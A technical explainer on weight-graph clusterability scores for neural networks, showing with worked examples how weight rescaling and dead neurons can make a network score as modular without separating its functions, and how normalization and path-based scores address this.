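# How neural networks can score as modular on weight-clusterability measures without separating function

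## What clusterability scores measure and what they leave out

The clusterability of a neural network is the degree to which its neurons split into groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well. Ordinary training has no term that favours such groups, so some researchers have added a clusterability regularizer, a term in the training loss that falls when the weights get a better clusterability score.

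One reason to study clusterability is to make networks easier to understand. If a network could be divided into parts, an engineer could work out what each part does and then combine the explanations. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give this motive in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, and Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, train networks to form clusters that a researcher could examine in isolation.

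The other reason is that if a dangerous or unwanted ability sat in one group of neurons, a developer could delete that group and keep the rest. Some methods pursue removal without any clusterability score. For example, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a procedure called "expand-route-ablate", which adds spare capacity to the network, steers the training updates from chosen data into that capacity, and then switches it off. The developer decides which data goes with which part. A clusterability regularizer doesn't include this information because it is a formula in the weights, while both reasons concern what the groups do.

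### From a network to a weight graph

The usual scores come from graph theory, so we first have to convert the network into a graph. Filan and colleagues build a weight graph in which every neuron is a node, including the inputs and outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. For convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, the nodes are channels (whole filter outputs), and the edge strength is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights linking two channels.

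Converting the network to a graph discards the sign of each weight, so weights of +3 and −3 give the same edge although they have opposite effects. It also discards the direction of each connection and all biases, even though a bias can determine whether a ReLU neuron ever activates. The graph doesn't depend on data either, so it is the same whether a neuron responds to every image or to none.

Newman warns in *Analysis of weighted networks* that edge weights help to find communities in a graph only where a larger weight means a closer tie. Air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo is heavy, but the two cities are neither close nor alike, so heavy traffic is a poor reason to put them in the same community. Whether larger weights mean closer ties is often doubtful in a neural network, since a large weight from a neuron that always outputs zero transmits nothing, while a small weight from a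 neuron with very large outputs may transmit a lot.

### Three scores

All three scores need a division of the neurons into clusters. A cluster here is any group of neurons assigned together, whether or not the group performs a separate function.

Write $d_i$ for the degree of neuron $i$, the summed strength of its edges. The volume of a cluster, $\mathrm{vol}(X)$, is the sum of the degrees of its neurons, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. Write $W(X,\bar X)$ for the total strength of the edges that run from the cluster to the rest of the network. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of a division into $k$ clusters is

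$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

A low score means the network is clusterable. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that minimizing the crossing weight alone often just splits one node off from the rest. Dividing by volume discourages this. A lone neuron has no edges to itself, so all of its edge weight crosses to other clusters and it adds 1 to the total, the most any cluster can add.

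Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the $k$ clusters with equal chance, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. Because every cluster is equally likely to be picked, small clusters count as much as large ones.

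If connections were perfectly even and the $k$ clusters equal in size, a fraction $1-1/k$ of each cluster's edge weight would leave it, and the n-cut would be $k-1$. Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters, so the even case is 11. Before training, their larger fully connected networks score between 10.2 and 10.4. Variation in edge strength alone allows a somewhat lower n-cut, so they also compare each trained network with copies whose weights they have shuffled within each layer.

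Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use an approximate method, spectral clustering. Von Luxburg stresses that this method is not guaranteed to come close to the best answer. A published n-cut is the score of the division the algorithm found, and another division may have a lower one.

The clusterability fraction $C$, from Golechha and colleagues, works on one weight matrix at a time. Each input neuron and each output neuron of the matrix belongs to one of $k$ clusters, and

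$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{I}(i \text{ and } j \text{ share a cluster})}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

$\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $C$ is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. It equals 1 when no weight crosses between clusters, and about $1/k$ when the $k$ clusters are equal in size and unrelated to the weights.

The third score, modularity or $Q$, comes from the study of social and biological networks. It compares the edge weight inside clusters with what a random graph would have if every node kept its degree. Newman gives the version for weighted graphs:

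$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between $i$ and $j$, $m$ is the total edge strength, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes share a cluster and 0 if they do not. Zero means no better than chance, and Newman treats values of about 0.3 or more as the usual sign of a good division. The formula carries over to neural networks easily enough. The standard search algorithm carries over less well, as *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports, because neural networks differ from the networks it was built for.

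$Q$ and n-cut are closer relatives than they look. When all $k$ clusters have the same volume, a little algebra gives

$$Q = 1-\frac{1}{k}-\frac{\text{n-cut}}{k}.$$

The highest possible $Q$ for $k$ equal clusters is $1-1/k$, so two perfectly separate halves score only 0.5. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) states the same maximum.

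### A network small enough to score by hand

Take a network with two inputs $x_1,x_2$, two hidden ReLU neurons $h_1,h_2$ and two outputs $y_1,y_2$. Every input connects to both hidden neurons, both hidden neurons connect to every output, all eight weights equal 1, and there are no biases. Both hidden neurons compute the same thing, and so do both outputs:

$$y_1=y_2=2\max(0,\;x_1+x_2).$$

It is hard to imagine a less modular network.

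Each input has degree 2, each hidden neuron degree 4 and each output degree 2, so the total volume is 16. The natural division puts $x_1,h_1,y_1$ in one cluster and $x_2,h_2,y_2$ in the other. Each cluster has volume 8. Four edges cross: $x_1$ to $h_2$, $x_2$ to $h_1$, $h_1$ to $y_2$ and $h_2$ to $y_1$. The n-cut is therefore

$$\frac{4}{8}+\frac{4}{8}=1.$$

No other two-way division has an n-cut below 1, so 1 is the minimum. If the two hidden neurons are in different clusters, each of the other four nodes has exactly one edge that crosses between clusters, because it connects to both hidden neurons. The crossing weight is therefore 4 wherever those nodes go. If one cluster has volume $V$, the n-cut is $4/V+4/(16-V)$, which is smallest at $V=8$, where it equals 1. If the hidden neurons are in the same cluster, the other cluster contains only inputs and outputs, which have no edges among themselves.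 All of its edge weight crosses, so it contributes 1 to the n-cut, and the cluster with the hidden neurons brings the total above 1.

Several divisions tie at that value, among them the rather silly one that puts both inputs with $h_1$ and both outputs with $h_2$.

For comparison, if the four crossing weights of the natural division are set to zero and the other four stay at 1, the network computes $y_1=\max(0,x_1)$ and $y_2=\max(0,x_2)$ as two separate calculations.

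| Score, natural division | All eight weights 1 | Crossing weights 0 |
|---|---|---|
| n-cut | 1 | 0 |
| n-cut divided by $k$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| $C$ (each weight matrix) | 1/2 | 1 |
| $Q$ | 0 | 1/2 |

All three scores put the all-ones network exactly at the chance level and the separated one at the best possible value, which is correct in both cases. But a network's scores can also move from the values in the left column towards those in the right one through changes that don't separate its functions.

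### Two ways to train for a better score

The n-cut is awkward to train on directly because it depends on how the neurons are divided into clusters, and that division can change abruptly as the weights change. Filan and colleagues use the graph Laplacian instead. If $A$ is the matrix of edge strengths and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees, the Laplacian is $D-A$. Dividing each row by the neuron's degree gives the normalized Laplacian, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2 and describe how easily the graph can be split into weakly connected clusters.

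Suppose every node is given a number, and every edge between nodes with different numbers adds a penalty, which is larger for stronger edges. If the graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number without any penalty, and the graph Laplacian has exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues. If weak edges join the pieces, the penalty is small, and so are those $k$ eigenvalues. The largest gap between successive eigenvalues can therefore suggest how many modules a network has. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses this gap to count modules.

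N-cut is quite tightly linked to the eigenvalues. Dividing a graph into clusters is a special case of assigning numbers to its nodes, and the derivation in von Luxburg implies that the $k$-way n-cut can never fall below the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. In the all-ones network the two smallest are 0 and 1, which confirms that its best two-way n-cut is 1. Conversely, Cheeger inequalities guarantee that a graph with a small $k$-th eigenvalue has a good division into $k$ clusters. Since an eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights (so long as no two eigenvalues coincide), gradient descent can lower it while also improving performance on the task.

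Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in a small network that classified shrunken images of handwritten digits. After each training step they also reset the length of every hidden neuron's vector of incoming weights, because training could otherwise lower the eigenvalues of a ReLU network by rescaling its weights, without changing its function. Averaged over ten networks, the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, with no loss of accuracy on new images. In networks where they had also deleted the weakest 90 percent of weights, the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy dropped from 93.4 to 89.6 percent.

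Dividing the n-cut by 12, the number of clusters, gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster. Even in the most clusterable group, with an n-cut of 5.51, that share is about 46 percent. These networks are more clusterable than before, but their clusters are still far from separate.

Golechha and colleagues fix the clusters in advance and then train the network to raise $C$. Most of their experiments use four clusters of equal size, made by cutting each layer's list of neurons into four consecutive blocks. They also tried choosing the starting clusters by how weights move together during training, but the small advantage this gave disappeared once training for $C$ began. With the clusters fixed, the regularizer shrinks every weight between clusters relative to the weights within them.

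In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the method raised the clusterability score $C$ for four clusters from 0.24, about the chance level, to 0.97 after two passes of further training.

The squaring in $C$ makes such numbers look better than they would as n-cuts, though. As a hypothetical example, not a measurement of Pythia, suppose a network has four equal clusters, with all weights inside clusters the same size and all weights between clusters a smaller size. A $C$ of 0.966 then means that a crossing weight is about 11 percent as large as an inside weight. But there are three times as many crossing weights, so together they hold about a quarter of the total absolute weight, even though 97 percent of the squared weight is inside the clusters.

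A researcher can also assign neurons to these clusters before the neurons have learned any function. Any separate functions the clusters develop must come from training, which encourages them only indirectly, by penalizing weights between clusters.

### What real modularity would require

Béna and Goodman distinguish structural modularity, which concerns the pattern of connections, from functional modularity, the degree to which modules do specialized and distinct work. They note that $Q$ is the popular measure of structure, but that there is no similar agreement about function. They start from a list of properties that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, two of which match the two reasons for wanting clusters. Information encapsulation means that a module has restricted access to information outside itself. Separate modifiability means that the other modules still work when one is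 damaged.

Turned into tests on a trained network, these give a working definition of real modularity with two requirements.

Clusters should have little input-dependent influence on each other. One test is to run the network on one input while replacing the signals that cluster A passes to cluster B with those A produces for a different input. If B's activity barely changes compared with how much it normally varies across inputs, then B can be understood without A. A constant signal from A doesn't count as input-dependent influence, because it carries no information about the input and a bias in B could replace it.

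Switching off one cluster, a procedure called ablation, should also make the network lose some abilities and keep the others.

A cluster can meet one requirement without meeting the other. An idle cluster passes the influence test because it doesn't affect any other cluster, but the network works just as well without it and not at all without the rest. Another cluster might be necessary only for recognizing trucks, yet depend heavily on all the other clusters. A developer could remove that cluster without harming the network's other abilities, but an engineer could not understand it in isolation.

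The all-ones network fails both tests, since changing $x_1$ moves both outputs by the same amount and switching off $h_1$ halves both. The version without crossing weights passes both tests. Most trained networks will fall in between, so in practice it is useful to check whether a rise in the score comes with less influence across clusters and more selective loss when units are switched off.

A degenerate solution is a setting of the network's weights that improves the clusterability score without making the clusters' functions more separate. Sometimes the network's function stays exactly the same, so the better score clearly reflects no gain in separation. When the function also changes, only influence and ablation tests can show whether the solution is degenerate. This concern has some support in practice, since Golechha and colleagues found that clusters in their highly clusterable networks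 were no more specialized than those in ordinary networks.

There are four known ways for a network to score as modular without separating function. Rescaling multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, which changes the edges of the weight graph but not the network's output. Dead or cut-off neurons can add weight inside a cluster, or form their own cluster, without contributing to the computation. One cluster can contain nearly all of the working network while the others do almost nothing. Clusters can also influence each other in ways the graph doesn't capture. For example, a normalization layer can rescale every neuron by a statistic computed from all of them, or a bias can hold a neuron so close to its threshold that a weak signal from another cluster determines whether it fires.

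## Rescaling weights without changing the function

Rescaling leaves a network's output unchanged on every possible input because of a simple property of the ReLU: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by that number. Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$. For any $c>0$,

$$\max(0,\,cz)=c\,\max(0,\,z),$$

$$\text{so}\quad \frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\;c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=v\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b).$$

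The next layer receives the same signal as before. The argument applies to all of the neuron's outgoing weights at once, and each hidden neuron can have its own $c$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, lists a matching symmetry for every activation function that scales in this way.

Rescaling makes the neuron's activation $c$ times larger but doesn't change what it contributes to each downstream neuron. Switching the neuron off therefore does the same damage before and after rescaling, and swapping in signals from a different input has the same relative effect on the other clusters. Since both tests of real modularity give identical results, any change in the score from rescaling is an artifact.

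### A clusterable version of the all-ones network

The two worked examples below are original derivations, not published results, and so are the other calculations that carry no source's name.

The all-ones network starts with a best two-way n-cut of 1. We can multiply the incoming weights of $h_1$ by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, and do the reverse to $h_2$. The edges between the inputs and $h_1$ and between $h_2$ and the outputs then have strength $c$, and the other four edges have strength $1/c$.

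Now put both inputs with $h_1$ and both outputs with $h_2$, the division that looked silly earlier. The crossing edges are the four weak ones, with a total strength of $4/c$. Each cluster contains two strong edges, which count twice, so its volume is $4c+4/c$. The n-cut is

$$2\times\frac{4/c}{4c+4/c}=\frac{2}{c^2+1}.$$

The normalized cut is $2/(c^2+1)$, which is 0.2 at $c=3$ and about 0.02 at $c=10$. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian has the same value for $c\ge 1$, so no other two-way division has a lower normalized cut, and rescaling can also reduce the penalty from a regularizer on this eigenvalue. The modularity $Q$ rises from 0 to $(c^2-1)/(2c^2+2)$. It reaches 0.3, Newman's usual sign of a good division, at $c=2$.

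Every path from an input to an output consists of one strong edge and one weak edge, and the weak edge crosses between the clusters. Everything the outputs receive therefore comes through connections that barely affect these scores. An engineer who trusted the scores would wrongly conclude that the two clusters hardly interact.

The same rescaling works with unequal weights. In any ReLU network with one hidden layer, we can split the hidden neurons into two groups, scale up the incoming weights of the first group, scale down those of the second, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. If the inputs have some connection to the first group and the outputs have some connection to the second, the two-way n-cut falls towards zero as the scaling factor $c$ grows.

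Deeper networks allow more clusters. We can split each hidden layer into an upstream half, whose incoming weights grow by a factor $c$, and a downstream half, whose incoming weights shrink by the same factor. The downstream half of each layer then has strong connections to the upstream half of the next. The inputs cluster with the first upstream half, and the outputs with the last downstream half. This gives one cluster per weight matrix, and the n-cut again goes to zero as $c$ grows.

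That matters for the regularizer Filan and colleagues tested. Their small network had three hidden layers and therefore four weight matrices, so the construction gives four clusters. The sum of the four smallest eigenvalues can't exceed the n-cut of any four-way division, so rescaling could push the three they penalized arbitrarily close to zero. Without a countermeasure, training could almost eliminate the penalty without changing the network's function.

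### The same weakness in $C$

The first example doesn't work for the clusterability fraction $C$, at least as Golechha and colleagues use it, because with their equal-sized clusters the inputs can't all be in one cluster and the outputs all in the other. If $x_1,h_1,y_1$ are in one cluster and $x_2,h_2,y_2$ are in the other, $C$ for the all-ones network is 1/2 for every $c$.

A slightly less regular network is enough to get round this. Keep those clusters. Give $h_1$ incoming weights $(1,0)$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outgoing weights $(1,1)$ to $y_1$ and $y_2$. Give $h_2$ incoming weights $(1,1)$ and outgoing weights $(0,1)$. The network computes

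$$y_1=\max(0,x_1),\qquad y_2=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_1+x_2).$$

Each weight matrix has three nonzero weights, one of which crosses between clusters, so $C=2/3$ in both. After the same rescaling as before, the first matrix has a weight of $c$ inside a cluster, one of $1/c$ inside and one of $1/c$ crossing. The second matrix has the same three values. In both layers,

$$C=\frac{c^2+1/c^2}{c^2+2/c^2}=\frac{c^4+1}{c^4+2}.$$

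At $c=3$ this is 0.988. The output $y_2$ still depends on both inputs exactly as it did before.

It is possible to say how far this can go. Let $r_h$ be the length of neuron $h$'s vector of incoming weights, and let $p_h$ be the share of its squared incoming weight that comes from its own cluster. For the matrix that feeds the hidden layer,

$$C=\frac{\sum_h r_h^2\,p_h}{\sum_h r_h^2}.$$

So $C$ is an average of the neurons' purities $p_h$ in which neurons with longer weight vectors count for more. In a network with one hidden layer, rescaling changes the lengths but not the purities, so it can't raise this $C$ above the highest $p_h$. In a wide, dense network before training, every $p_h$ is close to $1/k$, so rescaling can't raise $C$ much. Once a few neurons are nearly pure, though, enlarging their weights and shrinking those of the other neurons raises $C$ without making the others any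 purer. Rescaling can change $C$ more for a matrix between two hidden layers, because it can rescale both the rows and the columns. It can make a single weight inside a cluster so much larger than the others that the matrix's $C$ is close to 1.

Golechha and colleagues describe no step that undoes rescaling. They normalize the weights in the algorithm that searches for clusters, but not in the score they train on. Dividing by the total squared weight cancels a factor common to a whole matrix, but not factors that differ from neuron to neuron, which are the ones that matter here. Their image networks use ReLU without biases, so the rescaling symmetry holds exactly. It holds only approximately for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

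None of this shows that their training took the shortcut, and we can't tell from the values of $C$ alone whether it did. The plain average of $p_h$ over neurons would help, because rescaling a hidden layer doesn't change that average for the matrix connecting the inputs to the layer.

### Resetting the incoming weights after each step

Filan and colleagues point out in an appendix that clustering algorithms can more easily cut weak edges and keep strong ones when more weights are close to zero. They predict that a clusterability regularizer will therefore induce rescalings, which "do not make the network any more modular in any real sense".

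This is a prediction. They report no regularized network trained without the reset, so the extent to which gradient descent would do this remains unmeasured.

The reset, their Algorithm 2, enforces an incoming-norm constraint, a fixed length for each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias. It starts at the first hidden layer and works towards the output. For each neuron it does the following:

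1. Join the neuron's incoming weights and its bias into one vector, and compute the vector's length $\ell$.
2. If $\ell$ is not zero, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt2/\ell$.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by $\ell/\sqrt2$.

This is ReLU rescaling with $c=\sqrt2/\ell$, so the network's function doesn't change. Step 3 alters the incoming weights of the next layer, but the algorithm normalizes that layer afterwards, so one pass is enough. The output neurons keep the scale they have after the pass. Filan and colleagues chose $\sqrt2$ to keep the benefits of He initialization, a common way of setting starting weights in ReLU networks.

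In the rescaled all-ones network, $h_1$ has incoming weights $(c,c)$, with length $c\sqrt2$. Step 2 divides them by $c$, giving $(1,1)$, and step 3 multiplies the outgoing weights $(1/c,1/c)$ by $c$, also giving $(1,1)$. For $h_2$ the length is $\sqrt2/c$, and the same steps turn its incoming weights $(1/c,1/c)$ and outgoing weights $(c,c)$ into ones. This restores the original network, whose best n-cut is 1.

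After the reset, the second example has $C = 3/4$ in both layers for every $c$, rather than its original 2/3, because its neurons started with unequal incoming lengths, 1 and $\sqrt2$. Neither score is the true value. The constraint selects one of infinitely many equivalent versions of the network, and another convention, such as equal incoming and outgoing lengths, can select a version with a different score. Scores are therefore comparable only between networks scaled by the same convention.

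Filan and colleagues describe the reset as part of regularized training. If they scored the ten ordinary networks without resetting them first, some of the reported drop in n-cut could come from scale. The effect may well be small, but applying Algorithm 2 to both the regularized and the ordinary networks before scoring them would remove the doubt.

### What the constraint leaves open

The constraint deals only with rescaling symmetry in fully connected ReLU networks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, for a different set of measures, that rescaling is only one reason different weights can represent the same function, so a measure that ignores scale can still vary between equivalent networks.

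Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no symmetries beyond rescaling and reordering neurons, except where two neurons switch on at the same boundary. In the all-ones network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ switch on at the same boundary because both compute $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$. So $y_1$ can take its whole signal from $h_1$ with weight 2, and $y_2$ can take its whole signal from $h_2$ with weight 2, without changing the outputs. Each hidden neuron's incoming weights stay the same and already have length $\sqrt2$, so Algorithm 2 changes nothing. But the n-cut of the natural division drops from 1 to 1/2.

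This drop does, however, partly reflect some real separation gained on the output side. Switching off $h_1$ used to halve both outputs, and now it removes $y_1$ and leaves $y_2$ intact. The network achieves this by keeping two copies of one calculation. Both copies still depend on both inputs, so there is no gain in separation on the input side.

The situation is less clear for deeper ReLU networks. Zhao and colleagues report experiments in which a network was less likely to have such hidden symmetries the wider it was, and more likely the deeper it was.

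A dead neuron can satisfy the constraint as well as a working one. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) notes that weights feeding a BatchNorm layer can grow or shrink without changing the network's function, even if no other weights change to compensate.

Switching the activation function to tanh doesn't fully solve the problem either. Under certain conditions, the only exact symmetries of tanh networks are sign flips and reorderings of neurons, and neither affects the best n-cut. But tanh is nearly linear close to zero, so when a neuron's inputs are small, shrinking its incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones nearly preserves its function.

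### Weight decay as a brake

Many training runs include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this works against extreme rescaling. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias have length $a$ and its outgoing weights have length $b$, rescaling changes its share of the penalty from $a^2+b^2$ to

$$c^2a^2+\frac{b^2}{c^2}.$$

This is smallest when the incoming and outgoing lengths are equal, as *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) also notes. Rescaling by a large factor in either direction makes it much larger.

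The task itself provides no such resistance. Let $B$ be a neuron's squared incoming length, bias included, minus its squared outgoing length. Kunin and colleagues show that $B$ stays constant under gradient flow, an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps, if the loss contains only the task. The loss is flat in the direction of rescaling, so its gradient never pushes that way. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, find that $B$ shrinks exponentially in a network with one hidden layer:

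$$B(t)=e^{-2\lambda t}B(0).$$

Add a clusterability regularizer $R$ with weight $\mu$, and the same reasoning gives

$$\frac{dB}{dt}=-2\lambda B-2\mu\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \ln c},$$

where the derivative says how fast $R$ changes as the neuron's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink. At a balanced neuron $B$ is zero, and weight decay exerts no pull at all. Any slope in $R$ is then enough to start moving the neuron away from balance. Weight decay limits how far it goes but can't keep it at the balanced point.

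Some numbers help here. Filan and colleagues gave their regularizer a weight of 0.1, and in separate experiments with weight decay they used a strength of 0.00005. Suppose we apply both to the all-ones network, penalize its second eigenvalue, and let only $c$ vary. The combined penalty is

$$0.00005\times 4\left(c^2+\frac1{c^2}\right)+0.1\times\frac{2}{c^2+1}.$$

It is about 0.100 at $c=1$ and falls to a minimum of about 0.012 near $c=5.5$, where the n-cut is 0.06. So weight decay stops the rescaling, but only after the score has become nearly perfect. Weight decay would have to be about 70 times as strong for the minimum to lie at an n-cut of 0.5.

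Weight decay also reduces an imbalance slowly. Kunin and colleagues trained an image network with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001. At those settings, the exponential formula implies that an imbalance takes roughly 35,000 training steps to halve.

Real training doesn't follow the idealized equations exactly. Finite steps break the exact conservation of $B$, and *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) argues that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent also drives rescaled layers back towards balance, much as weight decay does. Both Filan and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues mostly trained with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, so the equations are only a rough guide to their networks. Golechha and colleagues list a high weight decay of 1.0 for their small transformer but don't list any for their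 image networks.

Weight decay is probably more helpful when networks aren't trained for the clusterability score. Cheng and colleagues found that when networks were trained with weight decay, the length of the whole weight vector was still informative about how well they generalize, even though rescaling can change it arbitrarily. A raw clusterability score might likewise be usable on ordinary networks, because nothing in their loss favours weight scales that raise the score. Adding the score to the loss removes this protection, since the loss then favours those scales.

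### Scores that rescaling cannot change

A researcher could also describe the network by quantities that are the same for all its rescaled versions, instead of choosing one version. For ReLU networks, the best-developed description of this kind is the path-lifting, which lists the product of the weights along each path from an input or a bias to an output. When a neuron's incoming weight on a path is multiplied by $c$ and its outgoing weight is divided by $c$, the product stays the same.

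In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) write each output of the network as a sum over paths, counting only paths whose neurons are all active on the given input. The products of the weights along each path don't quite determine the function alone, because two negative weights give the same product as two positive ones. According to Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, the products and the signs of the individual weights together determine the function.

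None of these works measures clusterability, but a path-based score is easy to define. It is the sum of the absolute values of the path products over paths that stay within one cluster, divided by the same sum over all paths.

| Network and division | Usual score, $c=1$ | Usual score, $c=3$ | Path share, any $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-ones, inputs with $h_1$, outputs with $h_2$ | n-cut 1 | n-cut 0.2 | 0 |
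| Second example, natural division | $C$ 0.667 | $C$ 0.988 | 0.5 |
| Two separate calculations, natural division | n-cut 0 | n-cut 0 | 1 |

The rescaled all-ones network gets the worst possible score on the path share, because every path from an input to an output changes cluster.

A large network has too many paths to list. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number at around $10^{53}$ for ResNet18, a standard image network. But a sum over paths can be computed without listing them. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out that the path norm, a related sum, is easy to compute, and the same approach works here. For a fully connected network, the first total is the sum of the outputs when every weight is replaced by its absolute value, every bias is set to zero and every input is 1. The second total is the same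 sum after the weights between clusters are deleted. The path share is the second total divided by the first.

Such a score would be immune only to rescaling. It counts paths through neurons that never activate, and its chance level drops with depth, from $1/k^2$ with one hidden layer to $1/k^5$ with four. It also changes under the redistribution of outgoing weights described above, which raises the path share of the all-ones network's natural division from 1/4 to 1/2.

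Another option is to stay with the weights and search over rescalings. Rouchouse and colleagues do this for theoretical guarantees on a network's error, which include a complexity term that can differ enormously between equivalent networks. In their experiments, choosing the most favourable rescaling typically made this term about four times smaller. The most favourable rescaling is useless for the n-cut because it brings the two-way score of practically any ReLU network close to zero. A researcher would have to use the least favourable rescaling or a fixed rule instead.

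Lebeurrier and colleagues offer one such rule, though for a different purpose. Their method picks the rescaling that makes ordinary gradient descent behave as much as possible like gradient descent on the path products. Rescaling only the starting weights this way let a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, reach the same accuracy in two thirds of the usual training time. They also cite earlier work in which extreme rescalings of the starting weights led to arbitrarily poor training. A regularizer that drives a network towards extreme scales could therefore harm its learning as well as its score, which is another reason to use a reset like that of Filan and colleagues.

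Attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, have a larger freedom of the same kind. An attention head compares positions using the product of its query matrix and its transposed key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by the inverse transpose leaves that product unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this freedom and a similar one for the value and output matrices, and adds that some position encodings restrict the choice. The invertible matrix can mix a head's channels as well as rescale them. In the simplest case, where the query matrix is square and invertible, multiplying it by its inverse gives the identity matrix, so its $C$ is 1 and the key matrix does all the mixing. Weight decay doesn't restrict rotations, because a rotation doesn't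 change the sum of the squared weights. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, find a related difference in a small linear network with the same structure, where rescaling has a conserved quantity like $B$ and rotation adds none. The freedom in attention layers matters for Golechha and colleagues' small transformer, since they trained all of its matrices for $C$. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the query-key and value-output products as the canonical description of a head, and a clusterability score computed on those products would not depend on how each product is split into matrices.

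## Dead neurons, cut-off groups and one dominant cluster

A dead neuron outputs zero on every input in the data, so its outgoing weights never carry a signal, but the weight graph still includes them. If the neuron's strongest connections lie inside one cluster, they add to that cluster's volume and lower the n-cut without changing the network's outputs.

### Padding the all-ones network

This example is derived, not observed in a trained network. We start with the all-ones network and its natural division, which has an n-cut of 1, and assume both inputs lie between 0 and 1. We then add a hidden neuron $d_1$ to the first cluster, with a weight of $M$ from $x_1$, a bias of $-M$ and a weight of $M$ to $y_1$, and add $d_2$ to the second cluster in the same way. The ReLU of $d_1$ receives $Mx_1-M$, which is never positive, so $d_1$ always outputs zero, and so does $d_2$.

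The crossing weight is still 4. But each cluster has gained two internal edges of strength $M$, which count twice, so its volume is now $8+4M$ and

$$\text{n-cut}=2\times\frac{4}{8+4M}=\frac{2}{2+M}.$$

At $M=18$ this is 0.1.

The incoming-norm constraint that Filan and colleagues use against rescaling makes the problem worse here. The incoming weight and bias of $d_1$, 18 and −18, form a vector of length $18\sqrt2$. Algorithm 2 divides them by 18, giving 1 and −1, and multiplies the outgoing weight by 18, giving 324. Each cluster then has a volume of $8+2(1+324)=658$, and the n-cut is $8/658$, about 0.012. The constraint fixes only the length of a neuron's incoming weights. The outgoing weights are normally limited by their effect on task performance, but a dead neuron's outgoing weights have no such effect.

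Large weights aren't necessary to lower the n-cut. Eighteen dead neurons per cluster, each with an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1, also reduce it to 0.1. Algorithm 2 doesn't change these neurons because they already satisfy the constraint.

| Network, natural division | n-cut | $C$, first matrix | $C$, second matrix | $Q$ | Path share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-ones | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
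| One dead neuron per cluster, $M=18$ | 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.45 | 0.991 |
| The same after Algorithm 2 | 0.012 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.494 | 0.991 |
| Eighteen dead neurons per cluster, weights of 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.864 |

All four networks compute the same function. The path share fails here too, because it counts paths through dead neurons.

Another way to look for modules is to compare where neurons get their inputs. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* does this by scaling each neuron's incoming weights to length 1, taking absolute values and computing the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer. In the all-ones network, $y_1$ and $y_2$ have identical inputs, so their similarity is 1. With one dead neuron per cluster and $M=18$, their similarity drops to 0.006. The networks in the paper's first experiments did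 not have this problem because they used a leaky ReLU, which passes on a tenth of any negative signal instead of blocking it.

### What could make the weights grow

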